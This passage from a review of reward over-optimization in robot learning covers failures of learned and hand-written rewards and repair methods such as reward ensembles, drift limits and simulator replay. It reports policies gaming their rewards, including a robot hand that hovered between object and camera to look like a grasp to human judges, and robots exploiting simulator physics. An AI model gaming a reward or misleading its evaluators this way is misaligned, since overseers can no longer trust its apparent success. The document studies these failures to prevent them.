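The usual checks did not reveal this. Robometer scores a success above a failure 85% of the time, but in most of the failures the arm achieves little. It scores a success above a wrong-drawer run only 54% of the time. The success rate also rose during training, as it does in the first rows of the table above.

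Luo's team turned the formula into a test that needs no training. They score runs of the starting policy and check whether an unwanted behaviour outscores the behaviours it would replace. The test's predictions held in all nine of their studies. On a cube-stacking task, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. In that arrangement, the rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. The test works only for failures that someone has thought of and that the starting policy already produces, so it would reveal little if the starting policy were an untrained quadruped that only falls.

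Direct evidence of over-optimization in walking robots is scarce, and Luo and colleagues cite measurements from language models and image generators. The closest case in legged-robot research may be LAPP's kettle task for robot hands, where success under weaker versions of the learned reward rose and then fell.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

An engineer can repair a hand-written reward by changing a term and training again, which now takes little compute. Noticing the fault can be harder, because a faulty policy can still score well. Bora's robot with the twisted waist earned more reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%).

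A low average error can hide a failure. Bora also tried to teach the humanoid to lift one leg, and made the task harder whenever the average error in joint angle was below 0.25 radians. The robot kept both feet on the ground, and the lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees, but the average error across all joints and the whole motion was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, or about 4 degrees. Bora recommends checking the largest error and whether the foot leaves the ground.

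Reweighting also can't fix a goal that the robot is unable to reach. Bora made seven changes to the reward, the starting poses and the exploration, and none produced a leg lift. The target pose put the robot's centre of mass 21 cm to the side of its supporting foot, so any robot that copied it would have toppled. The remedy was to tilt the supporting leg by 20 degrees in the target pose, which reduced the offset to 2 cm.

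### Repairing a learned reward

A neural network reward is harder to repair directly because it has no waist term to restore. The most natural repair is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, since these can cover behaviour missing from the original clips. This requires more labels and training, and it doesn't always work. For 50 rounds, Tien's team alternated between training the policy and adding comparisons of its latest behaviour, but performance remained poor. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on fresh feedback slows over-optimization, with smaller gains each time.

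New comparisons also don't help if people can't see the fault. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from Christiano's research in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the videos. More judgments from the same viewpoint would have reinforced this behavior. The team instead added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

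Another fix is to train several reward models and use the lowest score among them. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies this approach to language models. In the example of speed and height, the three models score the slow, tall robot 1, 5 and 3. The lowest score is 1, so the robot no longer gets a high reward for standing tall. But if all the models split the credit equally between speed and height, they all give 3, and taking the lowest score doesn't correct the error. Each extra model also adds computing time, and using the lowest score discourages good gaits that are unfamiliar to the models.

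Limiting how far the policy drifts from its starting point keeps it near behaviour for which the reward model has data. This requires a decent starting gait, and it holds back a robot that needs a very different gait. It can also fail. Tien's team penalized drift at four strengths, and performance got worse. They measured drift with a separate network, trained beforehand and then frozen, and the policy apparently exploited that network too. In Luo's experiments, policies that learned to open the wrong drawer had drifted about as far from the starting policy as those that didn't, so a limit on distance alone wouldn't have distinguished them.

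Luo's own fix requires no new labels. It re-renders each run with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, then scores the new images, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. With this change, training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. For the slow, tall robot, the equivalent would be setting the height to 30 cm in every clip before scoring it, which works only if someone knows that height is irrelevant.

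Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written reward and learn only a correction to it. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward and collect preferences between its behaviour and a reference policy's. The correction stays close to zero where the hand-written reward agrees with the preferences. Where the two disagree, the method lowers the score of the worse behaviour rather than raising the score of the better one.

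A hand-written reward can be repaired by adding a learned reward to it and aiming the preference comparisons at the hand-written reward's mistakes. In tests on simulated traffic, insulin dosing, pandemic policy and a small grid world, this method matched or beat rewards learned from scratch and methods that limit drift. In three of the four tests, the other methods often got worse with more comparisons, because small changes in a reward can greatly change the policy. On the insulin task, longer training with the repaired reward eventually reduced the true return. A script supplied the preferences, and none of the tests involved a robot. LAPP also adds a learned reward to a hand-written one, but it doesn't aim its comparisons at the hand-written reward's mistakes.

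### When the physics is wrong

A policy can also exploit the simulator, as Escontrela's A1 did by vibrating its feet. In such cases the reward may describe the task correctly, but the robot earns it in a way that real physics wouldn't allow. Dharna and colleagues describe simulated hide-and-seek players that learned to "surf" on boxes because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground.

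Adding a reward term to stop an exploit often leaves its cause in place. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), a collection of solutions to a simulated walking challenge, describes a robot whose legs passed through each other because the simulator didn't check for collisions between them. The robot's designers penalized thighs that crossed the centre line, but neither of the two penalty weights they tried fixed the problem. Simulating the collisions would have addressed the cause.

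Sometimes a small change in the reward formula is enough to prevent an exploit. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) penalizes the absolute value of the work that a quadruped's motors do. Without the absolute value, the robot would be rewarded for negative work, which it could produce by exploiting errors in the simulated contact with the ground.

An engineer can look for such exploits by keeping the policy and reward the same and changing the physics. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) does this for robots that handle objects. Its method records every physics step, replays the attempt exactly, and then runs it again with one simulation setting changed. In one case, a can that the robot had placed correctly jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s in a single physics step, with no part of the robot touching it. A gait that works only under one contact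 setting would also be suspect. Domain randomization varies the physics during training, but only the properties that the engineer chooses, so randomizing friction wouldn't have stopped the legs from passing through each other.

Some simulators are neural networks that learn to predict a robot's motion from data, and they can mislead much as a learned reward can. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained policies for the quadruped ANYmal D inside such networks and tested them in a conventional simulator. Policies trained inside the networks that the team had trained from scratch all fell or stood still. Across 19 networks, lower prediction error sometimes went with worse walking, and the planned tests didn't settle whether any check could predict a policy's quality. In a secondary analysis, a more useful check was to take a policy already known to walk and run it inside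 each network.
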